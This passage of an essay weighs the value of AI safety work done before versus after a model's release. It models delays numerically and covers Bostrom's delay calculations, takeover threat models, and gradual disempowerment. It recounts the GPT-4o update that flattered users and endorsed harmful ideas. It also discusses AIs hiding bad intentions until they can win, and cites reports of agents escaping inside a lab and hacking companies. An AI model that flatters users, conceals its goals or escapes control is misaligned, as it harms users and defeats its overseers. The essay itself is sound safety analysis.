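A three-day delay raises the chance of solving the problem by about 1 in 5,900. Diminishing returns reduce the value of a short delay and of one's own research in the same proportion, so they don't affect the comparison between the two. But they matter a great deal for anyone hoping that a long delay will solve the problem. Reaching a 90% chance would take about 20 years.

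Amodei could reply that researchers with powerful models to study will achieve far more per year. If their work became ten times as productive at the deadline, the first extra year would add about 12 percentage points instead of two, a large reduction in risk, but reaching 90% would still take almost nine years. Amodei's view also makes sense if the problem is known to be fairly easy, so that if it is still unsolved at the deadline, another year or two of work would probably solve it. Lifland's view requires only that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts what he takes to be Amodei's assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

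Häggström complains that the offer is too small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85. He writes that he would normally be grateful for three more months of life, but that Anthropic could also choose not to build the thing that endangers him.

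A long slowdown is harder to justify if it gives China the lead. Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years he wants, so he expects to need an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the United States slowing down alone, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal.

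### The people who die in the meantime

About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence could not end disease and ageing overnight, but if it could, a three-day delay would lead to about half a million deaths and a 126-day delay to about 21 million. Bostrom gives these deaths full weight. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery that may kill the patient, who will certainly die without it.

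His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by cutting death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. Once waiting is an option, a much smaller risk can justify a delay, provided that safety improves quickly enough. Ignoring the small value of the extra year itself, another year's wait is worthwhile when

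fall in risk during the year > yearly death rate × chance of success

In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year. With a 50% chance of success, a year's delay must therefore reduce the risk by at least 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. The logarithmic curve gives a reduction of 2.1 points, so even someone who cared only about people now alive should accept that delay. The required reduction rises as AI gets safer, because the people who die during the delay would more likely have been saved. With a 90% chance of success, it is 2.25 points, and 2.1 would no longer be enough.

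The rate of 1 in 40 overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that people with an average of 40 years left to live face a constant yearly risk of death, but most of them are young and will not die soon. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.75% of the world's population dies in a year. At that rate, and with a 50% chance of success, a year's delay is justified if it reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points.

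In most of Bostrom's scenarios the best delay is no more than a few years. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls far enough, or when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly but steadily. Under his model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and research does not reduce it. In several scenarios it is best to hurry towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old and the seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who have less to lose by waiting.

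Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He showed in a 2003 article that if they are counted, extinction is so much worse than a few years' delay that far longer waits can be justified. His results don't settle how long the world should wait, but they do give an estimate of what people alive today lose with each year of delay, and advocates of delay should be willing to defend that loss.

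He also warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. During a pause after AGI-level systems exist, slightly weaker AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to start a war, so the daily risk of death might rise. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that investors could lose confidence during a pause and progress could stop for much longer than intended. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as conditions change.

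Anthropic's delays carry little of this danger, since the company is still doing research and selling its existing models. A law requiring every company to wait several months would need more care. In Bostrom's models, it is better to end the wait early when safety tests go well and extend it when they go badly. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait, but Anthropic's own 14-day wait stays the same regardless of the test results.

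## AI safety work done after release

The value of safety work done after an AI system's release depends on whether people can see a fault and still undo it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update with a fault that its tests had missed, and withdrew it within five days. The argument for buying time, however, assumes that safety work is worth much more before release than afterwards.

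### The flattering update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the ratings weakened the part of the training that had kept the model from flattering people. The new version praised almost any idea, encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

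OpenAI had already done some of the relevant safety work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its published rules for its models discouraged flattery. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on AI, but its pre-launch checks did not yet include their work. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

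OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Free users had it back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

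Nobody knows how much harm the update did in those five days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote slogans praising hunger. OpenAI named mental health and emotional dependence among its concerns but did not estimate how many people were harmed.

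The share of the harm that the withdrawal prevented is easier to guess. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every 73 days. Suppose that the fault would otherwise have lasted until the next update, and that harm is proportional to the time a faulty model is in use. Withdrawing it after five days then prevents

1 − 5 ÷ 73 ≈ 93%

of the harm that a fix before release would have prevented. In the terms used for late projects, the residual value is 93%, and each further day of delay costs a little over one percentage point. The average hides differences between people, since someone who acted on terrible advice on Saturday gained nothing from the withdrawal on Tuesday.

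Work after release can also be better targeted. Suppose that before the launch, testers had time to check for only one of 20 equally likely faults. They would have had a 5% chance of preventing all the harm. After the launch they knew which fault to fix, so the same effort could prevent 93% of the harm. A year of safety work on a visible and reversible fault is therefore worth nearly as much after release as before, and may be worth more if nobody could have guessed what would go wrong.

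OpenAI could undo the release because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. A company cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody will get a second try with the most dangerous AI. They divide the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can safely test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

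Yudkowsky and Soares don't think gradual progress solves the problem of AI safety, because at some point an AI will have a real chance of taking over for the first time. Their book's online supplement, which a reader reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. Bob could first play dictator of a small town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Researchers might try to predict the AI's behaviour by studying the minds of weaker systems, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how those minds change as they become more capable.

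The deadline in this argument is the moment when an AI becomes able to take over the world, and that may come before release, because companies use their models internally first. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, and that such agents were hacking other companies by July. If a system able to take over the world escaped in this way, a safety test planned for the week before its release would be too late.

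Late work is worth nothing only if two conditions hold, and the GPT-4o update met neither. First, the failure must be irreversible, either because the people who would have fixed it are dead or because the AI can resist correction. Second, earlier and weaker systems must fail to reveal the problem, since otherwise people could release those systems and learn from their faults in time for the dangerous one.

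Much of the discussion is about what people could learn from weaker systems. One alignment researcher expects AI to progress gradually from doing an intern's work to doing a manager's, and expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually too. On this view, people would see increasingly large failures long before AI could kill everyone, so if humanity still failed, it would have missed many chances to prevent that outcome. Others replied that an AI with bad intentions would have good reason to hide them until it could win. Researchers can improve their monitoring each time they catch a weaker system scheming, but they can't find out whether that monitoring would catch an AI capable of taking over until they have one.

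The two sides agree that work done after such an AI has taken over is worth nothing. They disagree about the value of studying systems already in use. Suppose a year of such study would raise the chance of controlling the first AI able to take over by one percentage point if the lessons apply to that AI. Someone who is 90% confident that the lessons will apply should value the year at 0.9 percentage points, and someone who is 10% confident should value it at 0.1. In both cases, researchers do the work after the system they study is released but before the deadline that matters.

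A visible failure also has to change what people do. OpenAI launched its update despite its testers' doubts. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, compares the response to one of the 2026 attacks, on the AI company Hugging Face, with the response to hurricanes and floods. People were shocked, then some argued that the attack had happened in a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects. If people ignore such warnings, the years between the first failure and the last are much less useful than they could be.

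### Harm that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, the sudden kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock. In her example, set in 2040, AI has spread disinformation, filled homes with insecure devices and put huge numbers of people out of work. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of harms to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

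*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control that could happen without a final attack or an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers produce goods and pay taxes, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all this work, a government can live on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. The richest companies can use their money to weaken the laws that restrain them, and people may notice the problem only after they have lost the power to reverse it.

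Here the deadline is the point at which recovery becomes impossible, which could be years after any particular model is released. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they list where any tipping points lie among the questions for research. They also quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that if people gradually give up control to AGI, they will most likely do so between 2030 and 2040. If he is right, a project finished several years after the first AGI came into use could still be in time.

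A contribution then works much like an avoided tonne of CO2. Suppose a law keeps human officials in charge of welfare decisions that a government would otherwise have handed to AI. It prevents some loss of human influence whether it passes in 2027 or 2032. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, each bit of harm avoided has a small chance of being the bit that matters, as with Kagan's chickens. (The law may prevent less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI could lose ground to countries that don't.)

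Damage to a society can also shrink over time or cause further damage, whereas the warming from a tonne of CO2 stays roughly constant. If existing harm grows on its own at a yearly rate g, which is negative when society repairs it, then avoiding one unit of harm lowers the total n years later by (1 + g)ⁿ units.

| What happens to existing harm | One unit avoided 10 years before the date of interest | 5 years before | 1 year before |
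|---|---|---|---|
| Society repairs 10% a year | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| It stays the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| It grows by 10% a year | 2.59 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

Kasirzadeh's argument fits the last row, because she expects each disruption to reduce society's ability to correct the next one. Kulveit and colleagues also describe losses that reinforce one another, as when economic power is used to gain political power. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see AI taking over their work and institutions may organise against it, which could slow or reverse the trend. This would bring the world closer to the first row. The point of no return would come later or never, so late work would stay useful for longer. Preventing harm early would matter less, because society would have repaired some of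 it anyway, much as methane breaks down in the air.

At these rates, delaying a year of work by one year lowers its value by about a tenth if harm compounds, and raises it by about a tenth if harm fades over time. Whether the work comes before or after the release of a new model makes no special difference. But work done after the point of no return can't help prevent disempowerment, whereas avoiding a tonne of CO2 after warming passes 1.5 °C still reduces harm.

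Some of this work can hardly start before release. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort against gradual loss of control has to go into managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's basic needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, which is possible only once companies let it make them.

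The climate campaigner fears that people in AI safety will neglect work done after release, as climate activists neglected adaptation. Al Gore dismissed adaptation as laziness in 1992. He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation had by then fallen far behind efforts to cut emissions. The essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, who point out that controlling which systems companies build gets harder as the number of developers grows. A year spent helping society cope with AI may therefore become more valuable over time, relative to a year spent trying to prevent a release.

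### A series of deadlines

The amount of safety work needed may also change as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt uses the term *safety tax* for how much developers must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability. He expects the tax to be fairly low for the first AGI, because a system about as clever as a person would struggle to build its own power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. He expects it to peak when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent, then fall at much higher levels of capability because people will have learned to build systems that are safe by design. He isn't very confident in these predictions.

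One reason for the peak is that AI may learn to automate capabilities research before safety research, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If AI learned to do safety research first, the tax would be lower. Some of the most useful safety work may therefore be impossible until the early systems exist, but it has to be finished before the peak.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5% at the first stage, 20% at the middle stage and 5% at the last. These numbers are invented, but the risk peaks at the middle stage, as Cotton-Barratt expects. A safety project cuts the risk by a tenth at every stage that begins after the project is finished. The table gives the project's value as estimated today, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe happens first.

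| When the project is finished | Added chance of getting through all three stages |
|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 2.6 percentage points |
| Between the first and middle stages | 2.2 percentage points |
| Between the middle and last stages | 0.4 percentage points |
| After the last stage begins | 0 |

A project that misses the first deadline loses only about 15% of its value, while one that also misses the middle deadline loses about 85%. A year of work after the release of the first AGI could therefore be worth nearly as much as a year before it, even if every catastrophe is irreversible. Similarly, OpenAI's new checks for flattery came too late for the April update but in time for later ones.

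The table assumes that the same project helps at every stage. A new kind of AI could make old methods useless, and then each stage would need its own work. With the same invented risks, a project that helps only at the first stage is worth about 0.4 percentage points if researchers finish it in time and nothing if they finish it later. One that helps only at the middle stage is worth 1.8 points whether they finish it before or after the first stage. Cotton-Barratt would keep working on the safety of early AGI, since nobody can do that later, but would put more effort into preparing for the peak. This preparation includes political work, because governments and companies may need years to agree on how to meet a much higher safety tax.
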